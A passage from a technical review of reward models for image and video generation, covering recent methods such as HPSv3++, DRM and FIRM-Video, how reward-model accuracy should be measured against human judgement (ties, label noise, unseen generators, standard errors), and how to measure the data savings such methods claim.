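For example, if g is (3, −2) and h is (0, 1), then g′ is (3, 0). A small step along g′ leaves the loss on the old batch almost unchanged. This stage used 191,466 new pairs, with 285,000 old pairs for reference, and took about two hours on eight GPUs. Accuracy on HPDv3 fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%.

The unlabelled images come in during the second stage. The developers generated images for 11,914 prompts with three generators of very different strength, and for 3,000 more prompts with six checkpoints from reinforcement learning runs. That gave 53,742 groups of images. They then froze most of the reward model and trained the rest on a combination of losses:

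- The usual preference loss on 111,650 human pairs about aesthetics, which keeps the scores tied to human judgement.
- A Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of images from different generators. The label presumably comes from which generator is stronger, so no one has to look at the images.
- A term −log(1 + s), where s is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. It rewards the model for spreading its scores out.

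The reward model also receives an estimate of the generator's strength, computed from the images, and a measure of how far reinforcement learning has progressed. Further terms make the spread grow with both inputs but keep it bounded.

The second stage raised accuracy on HPDv3 from 76.5% to 86.7%. On the new Qwen-Image pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.1% for aesthetics and from 79.8% to 88.1% for fit to the prompt. It isn't clear what produced these large gains, but the spread term is an unlikely explanation. It is based on the observation that a reward model's scores are more spread out on familiar kinds of images, but doubling every score also doubles the spread without changing any ranking. Maximising the spread by itself kept accuracy on HPDv3 steady at about 77.5%.

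Ranking the generators against each other could well help on HPDv3, which contains many pairs from generators of unequal strength. It can't directly explain the gain on fit to the prompt, since the pairs that measure fit all come from Qwen-Image and the second stage used no human labels about fit. The published ablations vary the network that estimates the generator's strength, and accuracy on HPDv3 ranged from 77.8% to 86.7% depending on how that network was trained. They don't remove the losses one at a time, so a builder who wants to copy the method should do that first.

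On older data there was no gain over HPSv3. Accuracy was 66.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward's test set, and 70.5% against 72.2% on PickScore's.

Twelve annotators compared images from Qwen-Image trained against HPSv3++ with images from the same generator trained against HPSv3. Across 100 prompts, they preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. But HPSv3++ also has a newer backbone and was trained on the new human pairs, so the result doesn't show how much the unlabelled images contributed. The developers also report that the visual difference was less obvious with gentler training settings. Scoring an image takes about as much compute as with HPSv3. It requires one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, which doesn't have to generate any text.

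### An image generator as the backbone

A better backbone can also provide information that would otherwise have to come from labels. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model on an image generator. They argue that vision-language models learn mainly what a picture contains, whereas a network that can produce good pictures must have learned a lot about composition and detail.

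The reward model is the main network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its last three layers removed, leaving about 2 billion parameters, and a small scoring head added. For each preference pair, training converts both images to the generator's compressed representation, adds noise at a random level, scores the two noisy versions and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. The model therefore learns to score half-finished images as well as finished ones.

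DRM got 74.0% on HPDv3, compared with 66.3% for a version of HPSv3 of the same size and 76.9% for the full 7-billion-parameter HPSv3. DRM needed pretraining to do this well. With 256-pixel images, the pretrained network reached 71.9% after one pass through the data, while the same network with random starting weights reached 59.3% after one pass and 63.0% after three.

Generators are not always the better backbone at this size. On ImageReward's test set, DRM got 64.1%, while Su and colleagues got 66.3% from a vision-language model of similar size with far fewer pairs. DRM used 1.4 million human comparisons, and the paper has no runs with fewer. But the result on random weights suggests that pretraining teaches the model much of what it would otherwise have to learn from comparisons, so it would be worth training DRM on far fewer pairs, say 10,000.

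DRM's practical advantage is that it can score unfinished images, so reinforcement learning can reward each refinement step separately. Its accuracy on HPDv3 was still 73.0% at half the maximum noise and 65.1% at three quarters. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with these per-step rewards raised its average HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 10.28, compared with 10.07 when DRM scored only finished images and 9.71 when HPSv3 itself was the reward. It is encouraging that training with DRM led to higher HPSv3 scores than training with HPSv3 itself, but again no people judged the images.

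DRM can also steer generation without any training, by producing several candidates for each step and keeping the best. With six candidates per step, the average HPSv3 score rose to 9.49, but an image took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9. The paper doesn't compare this with making three ordinary images in the same time and keeping the best one.

### Checklists that a model fills in

Filling in VisionReward's checklist took about 1.5 million human choices. Strong vision-language models can now do this labeling. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such models to label 29,348 generated videos on three criteria, then trained a smaller model on those labels.

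To score how well a video fits its prompt, a language model first splits the prompt into yes-or-no requirements and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A commercial multimodal model then looks at frames from the video and judges whether each requirement is met. The score is the total importance of the requirements met, divided by the total importance of all the requirements. Suppose the requirements are that there is a bicycle (5), the bicycle is red (4), there is a blue door (3) and the bicycle is leaning on the door (3). A clip that meets all of these except that the bicycle is blue scores 11/15 = 0.73, which FIRM-Video's thresholds convert to 3 out of 5.

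For physical and visual coherence, another model lists the objects and actions it finds in the video without seeing the prompt, so it doesn't list things just because they were requested. The questions are then about whether each one stays consistent and moves plausibly. A fixed list of common defects covers technical quality.

Running all these models for every video would be slow, so the researchers ran them once to produce 88,044 labelled examples, each with a short written justification and a score. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these examples. They used human ratings only for testing, on 250 videos rated on three criteria each. Fine-tuning reduced the model's average error on the five-point scale from 1.33 to 0.78, close to the full pipeline's 0.73 and below GPT-5's 1.08.

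Part of that improvement could come from learning how strict to be, which doesn't help to rank videos. But the rank correlation with human ratings also rose, from 0.29 to 0.53 for coherence and from 0.60 to 0.69 for fit to the prompt. GPT-5 still ranked videos better on fit to the prompt, at 0.74.

Used as a selector, the model improved VBench scores for three video generators. With Wan2.1-1.3B, the clips it chose from sets of eight scored 82.36, compared with 81.70 for the next-best selector and 80.40 for a random choice. VBench measures 16 qualities separately, and for each one the researchers selected clips by whichever of their three scores was most relevant. The totals are therefore somewhat inflated, because they combine different selections, while a user gets only one clip per prompt.

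To score a video on all three criteria, the model writes three answers, each ending in a whole number from 1 to 5. This is slower than using a scoring head, and several clips in a GRPO group will often get the same score. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train a generator.

### Rubrics written for each image

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) have the reward model write its own checklist. Their Thinking Reward Model lists things to check based on the prompt and the image, answers yes or no to each, summarises the answers under a few headings and gives a final score. Because the list depends on the image, it can include a defect that no general checklist mentions.

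A larger model wrote the checklists and scores for about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edited ones, but human experts still reviewed the checklists and corrected the scores. Training on these examples raised the accuracy of the backbone, Qwen3.5-9B, from 58.9% to 70.1% on GenAI-T2I and from 59.4% to 65.8% on MMRB2-T2I, both benchmarks of human comparisons.

A second stage used about 4,000 image pairs with no human labels. The first-stage model scored both images in each pair, and the one with the higher score was labeled as preferred. Like the pseudo-labels in GAN-RM, these labels add no information about what people like. They can still make the model more consistent, because its written evaluations vary a little and training on the pairs rewards scores that separate the two images. Accuracy rose to 71.2% and 67.9%.

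Bai and colleagues first tried a Bradley-Terry reward for this stage, and the scores drifted to the two ends of the scale. That reward keeps rising slightly as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the order is already right. GRPO probably makes this worse by amplifying tiny differences in reward. They replaced it with a reward that stops rising once the gap exceeds a fixed margin. The model writes eight evaluations of each image, and an evaluation of the preferred image earns 1 if its score exceeds the rejected image's average by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. With a margin of 0.05 and an average of 0.60 for the rejected image, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 both earn 1, while 0.64 earns 0.

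HPSv3 scored 70.8% and 60.2% on the same two benchmarks, so the Thinking Reward Model was clearly ahead on only one of them. The Thinking Reward Model's figures also exclude pairs to which it gave equal scores. A model that writes its scores as text will produce more ties than one with a continuous head, and the tied pairs are probably the hard ones, so the true lead may be smaller.

Used as a reward, it raised scores on GenEval, an automatic test, from 0.66 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.73 for FLUX.1-dev. An image-editing experiment suggests that keeping scores spread out, which HPSv3++ emphasizes, doesn't guarantee a better generator. After 300 training steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 15% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 51% with EditScore, a reward model eight times its size. Yet the models trained with them edited about equally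 well, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on the ImgEdit benchmark.

The main drawback is the computation needed for scoring. A reward model with a head needs one pass per image, while this one has to generate a whole written evaluation. In a training run like Ban and colleagues', with 1,152 new images per step, 300-word evaluations would total about 350,000 words per step. The extra computation matters much less when picking the best of ten images, and the written checks help a developer see why an image lost.

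### No preference labels at all

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses no human comparisons and trains no reward model. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about each generated video's fit to the prompt, physics and visual quality. The desired answers are fixed in advance. For physics and visual quality, they are the answers the same model gave about a real clip with the same caption, and the developers kept only clips for which every answer was yes.

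The training signal is the probability that the vision-language model gives, word by word, to the desired answer, which includes a short explanation. The gradient runs back through that model and the last few refinement steps into the generator, and it gives more precise information about what to change than a single score does. The drawback is that every training step has to run this gradient through a 7-billion-parameter model. The developers used 16 large GPUs to train a 1.3-billion-parameter generator.

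After training with 5,077 captioned clips and 24,252 questions, the generator Wan2.1-1.3B scored 55.38 on VBench-2.0. That was 2.39 points above its starting score and 1.83 points above the same generator trained with VideoAlign, whose reward model used 182,000 human-labelled pairs.

An existing model can already replace a large preference dataset for judging facts about a video, at least on this benchmark. The same is not true of taste. In Su and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% on WhatsUp but predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance. A studio that wants a particular look would still need people, or a target set, to define it.

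## Checking a reward model against human judgement

Every method so far produces a network that scores each output, and the builder has to find out whether people agree with the scores. The easiest check compares them with existing human choices that were held out of training. If the model passes, the builder can repeat the comparison on outputs from generators missing from the training data. After that, people can judge the outputs the model selects and those a generator produces after training against it.

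### Pairwise accuracy

For n held-out preference pairs,

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(preferred) > r(rejected)) / n.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the gaps between them are distorted, which matters in GRPO. The held-out pairs need prompts and images that don't appear in the training pairs, because the model may have memorized any that do.

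Most of the pairs should come from a single generator, because best-of-N selection and GRPO compare outputs of one generator. These pairs are also harder to judge. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025), the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people's choices on 79.7% of image pairs from different generators, but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same one.

A test that mixes generators can be misleading. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, predicted the human choices in three sets of video comparisons using only the names of the two generators, and were right 74% to 78% of the time. Anyone who reports accuracy on mixed generators should also report this baseline.

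### Human ties and tied scores

People sometimes find two outputs equally good. Most tests leave these pairs out because there is no preferred output to predict. *WorldReward* (2026) includes a benchmark of 760 pairs of camera-controlled videos that keeps "tie" as a third answer, so a model must also predict when people see no difference. Including ties makes a test harder. Jin and colleagues report that their model scores 73.7% without human ties and 65.4% with them. A builder who only needs a ranking can drop tied pairs, but should say how many there were.

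The evaluation also needs a rule for tied reward model scores, and the choice can change the result completely. The table gives average accuracies for five of the nine video reward models that Li and colleagues tested. They report results with ties counted as wrong and with ties left out, and the figures that give ties half credit are calculated from the tie rates. VideoAlign is the model they call VideoReward.

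| Reward model | Pairs with tied scores | Ties count as wrong | Ties count as half right | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 0% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 73.6% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.2% | 50.7% |

VisionReward ranks seventh of nine under one rule and second under another. LiFT is about as good as guessing, but it looks far worse if ties count as wrong.

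Giving ties half credit is the fairest rule for best-of-N selection, because someone has to deliver one output and can only choose at random between tied ones. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a model that often ties. Leaving ties out usually makes a model with coarse scores look better than it is.

When a model writes its score as a digit, a builder can reduce ties by averaging all the digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4. This reduced ties from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B from about half of all pairs to less than 1%. Asking the same model to write two decimals didn't help, because it used only nine different values.

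### The ceiling from disagreement

A perfect reward model still disagrees with every wrong label. Suppose each test label is correct with probability q, and the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. A model that puts a share a of the pairs in the right order will then have

measured accuracy = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With a = 1, this is q, so the share of correct labels is the ceiling. Solving for a gives

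a = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

The agreement between ImageReward's annotators implies that at most about 78% of its labels are correct. If 78% are correct, then HPSv3, which matches 66.8% of the labels, orders 80% of the pairs correctly. This is a rough estimate, because annotators and models tend to fail on the same close pairs, and some pairs have no right order.

More votes per test pair raise the ceiling, but they don't remove differences in taste. With q = 0.78 and independent errors, the majority of three votes is right 88% of the time, and the majority of five is right 93% of the time.

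Dropping unclear pairs also raises the ceiling. Hu and colleagues removed pairs whose three annotators disagreed strongly or gave an average rating close to the midpoint. They also removed easy pairs, on which at least 90% of the answers from nine AI judges agreed. They kept about half of the human-rated pairs, and annotators agreed on 95.3% of the image pairs that remained. A score on such a test measures performance on hard pairs with clear answers, not how often the model will agree with people on a generator's ordinary outputs.

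Wrong labels can also make a reward model look less accurate than it is. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang et al., 2026) found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, a widely used set of about 1,700 image comparisons. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. On the remaining pairs, HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and seven of the eight reward models tested gained 9 to 11 points. Some of that gain comes from removing close pairs, but wrong labels must have caused some of the apparent errors.

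### Generators missing from the training data

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and fail on outputs from another generator. Lian and colleagues checked their SoliReward model for this with two test sets, one from the same in-house videos as their training data and the other from Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

| Reward model | Physics and deformity, in-house | Physics and deformity, other generators | Fit to the prompt, in-house | Fit to the prompt, other generators |
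|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoliReward | 78.5% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| VideoAlign | 54.4% | 71.6% | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| VideoPhy | 67.4% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 60.5% |
| VisionReward | 58.5% | 50.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 49.9% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 10.6% |
| LiFT | 52.6% | 61.1% | 1.8% | 7.4% |

SoliReward kept its accuracy on physics and deformity but lost almost 19 points on fit to the prompt, a weakness that testing on in-house pairs alone would not have revealed.

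Only SoliReward was trained on in-house videos. VideoAlign was trained on neither set, so its rise from 54.4% on the in-house videos to 71.6% on those from other generators doesn't mean it generalises well. The videos from other generators may be easier to tell apart, since they come from four systems of different strength.

The very low accuracy figures for fit to the prompt come from tied scores. Without ties, LiFT's 1.8% would mean that it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Lian and colleagues explain that LiFT and UnifiedReward output only a few different values, so many videos get the same score, which lowers accuracy. On physics and deformity, the two models' accuracy was between 44% and 61%.

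Tied scores can lower accuracy more on a new generator than on a familiar one. Lian and colleagues trained a version of their model with an ordinary linear head. Its scores for fit to the prompt collapsed to a few values on both test sets, but its accuracy was 72.4% on in-house videos and 31.9% on the others. A builder should therefore count the tied pairs on each new generator before interpreting the accuracy.

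All these figures use Lian and colleagues' own labels and criteria. SoliReward was trained on labels made with the same pass or fail rules, while the other models were trained on people's answers to different questions. Part of its lead therefore comes from a closer match to the test's definition of quality. Testing on labels from an outside group would separate this effect from any advantage in the model itself.

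Image reward models have the same difficulty with new generators. Lai and colleagues collected human choices between posters and kept pairs on which at least three of four annotators agreed. On posters from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 matched the human choice in 72.9% of pairs and PickScore in 66.7%. On posters from the newer Seedream and Qwen-Image generators, HPSv3 fell to 41.2% and PickScore to 44.1%. The newer posters are closer in quality, which could explain a fall towards chance (50%) but not below it. The models probably reward something that people cared less about than lettering and layout.

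A table of win rates can show whether a reward model favours generators represented in its training data. Li and colleagues calculated how often each of four video generators won its comparisons according to people and to VideoAlign's scores. Sora, which was absent from VideoAlign's training data, won 61.9% of its comparisons according to people but 47.9% according to the scores. CogVideo, an early version of which was in the training data, won 28.1% according to people and 40.9% according to the scores. The other two generators fitted the same pattern, although with only four it would arise by chance one time in eight.

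### Selected and trained outputs judged by people

Once a reward model has good accuracy, the builder can test it on its real task with best-of-N selection, which doesn't require training a generator. For each of a few hundred prompts, the builder generates N outputs and asks people to compare the model's choice with a random one from the same set. A harder test is to compare it with the choice of an existing reward model. When both models choose the same output, the result is a tie and needs no human judgement.

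Training a generator with the reward model comes last because it requires the most resources and can expose reward hacking. Raters should compare the trained generator's outputs with those of the original generator and of a copy trained for the same number of steps with an existing reward model. The outputs should come from the same prompts and starting noise, and raters should see them in random order and without labels. Including a few pairs of identical outputs shows whether the raters are paying attention. In a validation study by Li and colleagues, raters correctly called all 64 such pairs ties.

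The raters should not be the people who supplied the training labels. If the original annotators all liked warm light, the reward model will have learned to favour it, and the same annotators will approve of its choices. New raters can show whether other people share that taste. They also should not receive the original instructions, unless those instructions describe what users want.

### Scoring the result with another reward model

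Many papers replace the human comparison with average scores from PickScore, HPS or ImageReward. This is circular when the new model and the metric have the same biases. Both may have learned from the same comparisons or from annotators with similar habits. They may also miss the same defects because they have similar backbones. For example, PickScore, HPSv2 and GAN-RM all build on CLIP, while HPSv3 and UnifiedReward both build on Qwen vision-language models.

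In the most extreme case, the same model chooses the training pairs and scores the trained generator. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) calls this an oracle reward model. A rise in that score shows that the optimisation worked, but it adds no evidence that people like the outputs more.

Different reward models can also be circular. Suppose a model's score is the sum of an output's true quality, its colour saturation and a random error, all independent and with a standard deviation of 1. A second model adds up the same quality and saturation but makes its own random errors. The best of ten outputs by the first model's score is 1.54 standard deviations above the average. For any other quantity X, the average gain from this selection is

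gain in X = 1.54 · cov(r, X) / sd(r)

where r is the first model's score, cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation. The second model's score rises by 1.78, but true quality rises by only 0.89. Half of the apparent improvement is saturation. If the ten outputs didn't differ in quality at all, the second model's score would still rise by 1.09.

The example is realistic, since HPS rewarded over-saturated colours in Hong and colleagues' experiments. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and aesthetic style as other features that a generator can exploit.

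A metric is more informative when it is less closely related to the reward model used in training. When Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo against SoliReward, it scored 0.330 on VideoAlign's motion metric, compared with 0.161 when they trained it against that metric itself. SoliReward and VideoAlign have different backbones and training labels, so shared bias is a less likely explanation for the higher score, but the result still doesn't replace a human comparison.

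General-purpose AI judges are another substitute, but the order of the images can decide their answer. In Lai and colleagues' poster tests, Qwen3-VL-Plus picked the better poster in 98.7% of pairs when it came first and 14.2% when it came second. Anyone who uses such a judge should show it every pair in both orders.

### How certain the result is

The standard error of a win rate p from n independent judgements is

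SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

GAN-RM's 74.4% win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 is based on 700 judgements, from 14 volunteers on 50 prompts. If all 700 were independent, the standard error would be 1.7 points. But people who look at the same two images tend to agree, so their judgements provide less information than judgements of different images. If only the 50 prompts count as independent, the standard error is about 6 points.

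The truth is usually in between. With m votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between votes on the same prompt,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.2, the standard error for GAN-RM would be 3.1 points. Even with a standard error of 6 points, the 95% interval would run from about 62% to 87%, well above 50%. Spreading the same 700 judgements over 350 prompts, with two votes each, would have reduced the standard error from 3.1 to 1.8 points.

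The first formula also applies to pairwise accuracy. At 66% accuracy, 1,000 independent test pairs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 4,000 pairs.

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because the pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference. Out of n pairs, if only the first model is right on b and only the second is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. For example, if two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs and the first is right on 115 of those, it leads by 3 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate tests would give a standard error of 2.1 points, making the lead look much less certain.

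If several pairs share a prompt, a builder can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the result varies. This means repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's pairs and votes together, and recomputing the result each time.

### Current benchmarks

Public benchmarks are useful for rejecting weak models and comparing a new one with its competitors. The table gives the highest 2026 scores from the papers discussed here.

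| Benchmark | What it contains | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image part | 1,000 image pairs, mostly from recent generators | Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4%, RubricRM 72.0% |
| GenAI-Bench, images | About 1,700 image comparisons | RubricRM 74.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.9% |
| MJ-Bench | Image pairs on fit to the prompt, safety, quality and social bias | Su and colleagues' model 68.0% on fit to the prompt |
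| VideoGen-RewardBench | Comparisons of videos from 12 generators | UnifiedReward 2.0 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | Comparisons of videos from 10 generators | UnifiedReward-Flex 80.8% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Video comparisons, 116 of them in this test | IsoVRM-VR 69.0% |
| IsoVRBench | 8,000 video pairs that differ in a controlled way | VideoAlign 73.3%, people 96.4% |

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists the four parts of MJ-Bench. Papers use the name GenAI-Bench for two different works, whose scores may not be comparable.

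On Multimodal RewardBench 2, older models that output a single score do much worse than newer models that reason in text before deciding. Among the older models, Kan and colleagues report 60.2% for HPSv3 and 57.6% for PickScore, and Hu and colleagues found 54.0% for ImageReward. Among the newer ones, RubricRM, which has only 9 billion parameters, writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt and scores both images on it. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that comes close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

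RubricRM compares two images at a time, so using it for GRPO takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 images would require 276 written judgements, while a scoring head requires 24 passes.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,000 pairs, the gap between 74.4% and 72.0% is within sampling error, and HPSv3's score ranges from 58.5% to 60.2% across papers. On the 116 pairs of MJ-Bench-Video, IsoVRM-VR leads VideoAlign by three pairs. The top score on VideoGen-RewardBench, 77.5%, is almost the same as the 77.4% that Li and colleagues achieved from the generators' names.

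IsoVRBench avoids much of this problem by changing one property of a video at a time. For example, it cuts a clip into six segments and reorders them, so the frames are the same but the action makes no sense. People always preferred the original. VideoAlign preferred it 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine reward models preferred it at most 50% of the time. Giving the models more frames hardly helped on average. The pairs don't need individual human labels, so a builder can make the same test from a new generator's outputs.

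### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of best-of-N selection fairly well. Hu and colleagues used seven general-purpose models to choose the best of eight outputs on four kinds of task. The correlation between a model's score on their benchmark and the quality of its choices was above 0.8 for every task and generator. However, they measured that quality with automatic metrics, and none of the seven models was a trained reward model with a scoring head.

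The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate reward models train better generators. *RewardDance* (2025) found that larger and more accurate reward models led to better generators. In text-to-video training, a 1-billion-parameter reward model improved the starting generator's fit to the prompt by 28%, and a 26-billion-parameter one improved it by 49%. The same paper warns that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better results. Lian and colleagues' reward models, for example, had nearly equal accuracy but produced generators of unequal quality.

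Li and colleagues trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on 160,000 automatically constructed pairs with no human preference labels. It has the same backbone and size as VideoAlign but trailed it by 1.7 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, 2.0 on GenAI-Bench and 5.2 on MJ-Bench-Video. They then used each reward model to train the same video generator with GRPO. In 240 judgements across 80 prompts, people preferred the videos from the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 56.2% of the time.

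The standard error is about 4 points after accounting for agreement between votes on the same prompt. The result is therefore only weak evidence that IsoVRM-Q2 was the better reward, but it does not support the benchmarks' ranking.

*R-Align* (2026) trained two language models, each with a different reward model. The reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed.

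Benchmarks mostly contain ordinary outputs, but training pushes the generator toward outputs with unusually high scores, where the reward model may be much less reliable. A builder can test this by saving checkpoints during a short training run and having people compare a few hundred pairs of outputs from those checkpoints. If the reward model's pairwise accuracy is 70% on the original generator's outputs and 55% after 200 steps, further training against it is unlikely to help, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

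## Measuring how much data a method saves

Pairwise accuracy also makes it possible to measure data efficiency. A builder trains a reward model on a few hundred human judgements, then on more and more of them, and plots its accuracy on a fixed human test set against the label budget. The data efficiency of a method is the budget it needs to reach a given accuracy. If A(B) is the accuracy after B judgements, the budget for accuracy a is

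B(a) = the smallest B for which A(B) ≥ a,

and a new method saves a factor of B_old(a) / B_new(a) over an old one. If the old method needs 40,000 comparisons to reach 65% and the new one needs 10,000, the saving at 65% is a factor of four. It may be quite different at 60% or 70%, so a claimed saving means little without the accuracy at which it holds.

### A published curve for two backbones

*ImageReward* reports enough accuracy figures to draw part of such a curve for two backbones. The column for no human labels shows how well each backbone's ready-made image-text matching score predicts people's choices.

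| Backbone | No human labels | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts | 8,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.8% | – | – | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| BLIP | 57.8% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 65.1% |

Every 1,000 prompts provided about 15,000 pairs. With BLIP, 5.3 of the 7.4 points gained came from the first 1,000 prompts, so most of the improvement occurred below the smallest budget tested.

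BLIP with 1,000 prompts did as well as CLIP with 8,000. Someone who compared only those two models could report an eightfold saving in labels, but all of it would come from the backbone.

Beyond 1,000 prompts, BLIP's accuracy rose by only about 0.7 points with each doubling of the data. At that rate, a method that needs a tenth of the labels would be only 2.3 points more accurate when trained on the same amount of data, and replacing CLIP with BLIP at 8,000 prompts raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Training settings can matter even more. When Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on the same labels with different numbers of trainable layers, accuracy on their own test set ranged from 78.4% with the image encoder frozen to 83.3% with 20 of its layers trainable. A learning rate that was too low reduced accuracy by 1.5 points.

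### Five hundred samples against a million labels

Liu, Zhan and colleagues give the amount of training data as 0.5K for GAN-RM and 1M for Diffusion-DPO, but these are different kinds of data. Diffusion-DPO's million are human choices between two images, while GAN-RM's 500 are target images that nobody compared.

The two datasets also serve different purposes. Diffusion-DPO's human-labelled pairs train the generator directly, while GAN-RM's targets train only the discriminator. A closer comparison is between the pairs used to train each generator, which number 20,000 machine-labelled pairs for GAN-RM and a million human-labelled pairs for Diffusion-DPO. GAN-RM also benefited from a pretrained CLIP network and from new pairs in each round.

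The comparison has no curve for Diffusion-DPO either. If Diffusion-DPO would have gained most of its benefit from 20,000 of its human preference pairs, the other 980,000 are a poor measure of how much data GAN-RM saved.

A small label count can also leave out older human labels that the method relies on. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes a variant of DPO that used about 180,000 of Pick-a-Pic's pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30,000 for SDXL, while the baselines used the full dataset. But every pair also carried labels from four existing models, including PickScore and HPSv2, whose training took more than 1.2 million human comparisons. It's reasonable to report only the new labels, since a builder who can download those models doesn't have to pay for the comparisons again, but this doesn't show that 30,000 judgements are enough to learn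 what people like. A fair report gives both the new judgements and the older ones.

A large pretrained model can also replace labels. *RationalRewards* trains a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs, 50,000 of them for text-to-image generation, and reports that this is 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models use. A 32-billion-parameter teacher model received each pair with the human choice and wrote an explanation for the choice. The method kept the explanation if the teacher could recover the choice from it without the label, which happened about 72% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter student model then learned from these explanations. The paper attributes the saving to the teacher's pretrained knowledge.

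They also trained the student on the same amount of data from the teacher without the human choices. This version scored 57.4% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 64.2% for the full method and 59.4% for the student before training, so the human choices clearly helped. But the natural baseline for measuring how much data the explanations save is the same student with an ordinary scoring head, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 80,000 pairs.

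*RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest budget, with 30 preference pairs for each of 16 video qualities, or 480 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger commercial model, wrote a scoring guide explaining why people preferred one video in a pair. The researchers kept the guide only if scoring both videos with it ranked them as people had. They then trained a smaller model to score videos with such guides and later to write its own. Each pair also came with human scores showing how far apart the two videos were, which gave more information than a single choice. The ablations all used 480 pairs, so they don't show how much worse the result would be with 48 pairs or how much better with 4,800.

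The number of pairs is a poor measure of human work. The dataset in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) has 918,315 pairs, but three annotators judged each one on four qualities, which makes about 11 million judgements.

### What each approach consumes

The next table lists the inputs separately. The human judgements in it are those used to train the reward model and exclude the work of choosing targets.

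| Approach | Human judgements | Target items | Generated samples | Machine-made labels | Pretrained backbone | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on human pairs (HPSv3) | 1.52 million pairs, many with nine or more votes | None | About 1 million images | None | 7B vision-language model | Fine-tuning the backbone |
| Pass or fail labels (SoliReward) | 250,000 | None | 250,000 videos | None; 500,000 pairs derived from the human labels | Vision-language model | Fine-tuning the backbone |
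| Target set (GAN-RM, images) | None | 500 | About 200,000 images for DPO, plus the discriminator's negatives | 20,000 pairs | CLIP | 24 hours of sampling and 2 of training on four GPUs, for SD 1.5 |
| Updated discriminator (Adv-GRPO with DINO) | None | Eight per prompt, made by Qwen-Image | 16 images per prompt in each group | "Target" or "generated" for each image | DINOv2 | About 1,000 training steps on eight GPUs |
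| Human pairs plus converted data (Su and colleagues) | 119,765 pairs | None | The images in the human pairs | 37,444 pairs converted from existing annotations | 2B vision-language model | Fine-tuning nine layers |
| Explanations from a teacher (RationalRewards) | 80,000 pairs | None | The images in the pairs | Explanations and scores | 8B student and 32B teacher | Running the teacher on every pair, then fine-tuning |
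| Scoring guides (RewardVerse) | 480 pairs with scores | None | The videos in the pairs | Guides from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vision-language model | Reinforcement learning on written scores |

The cheapest row depends on what the builder already has. A studio with an archive of finished work gets its targets at almost no cost, while a studio without one might have to look through thousands of pictures to find 500 good ones. Generating 200,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is affordable, but generating 200,000 clips with a large video generator could cost more than the human labels they replace.

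### Tests that vary the amount of data

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao and colleagues varied the number of target images and measured DINO similarity, the cosine similarity between DINO's features for a generated image and a reference image.

| Target images | DINO similarity |
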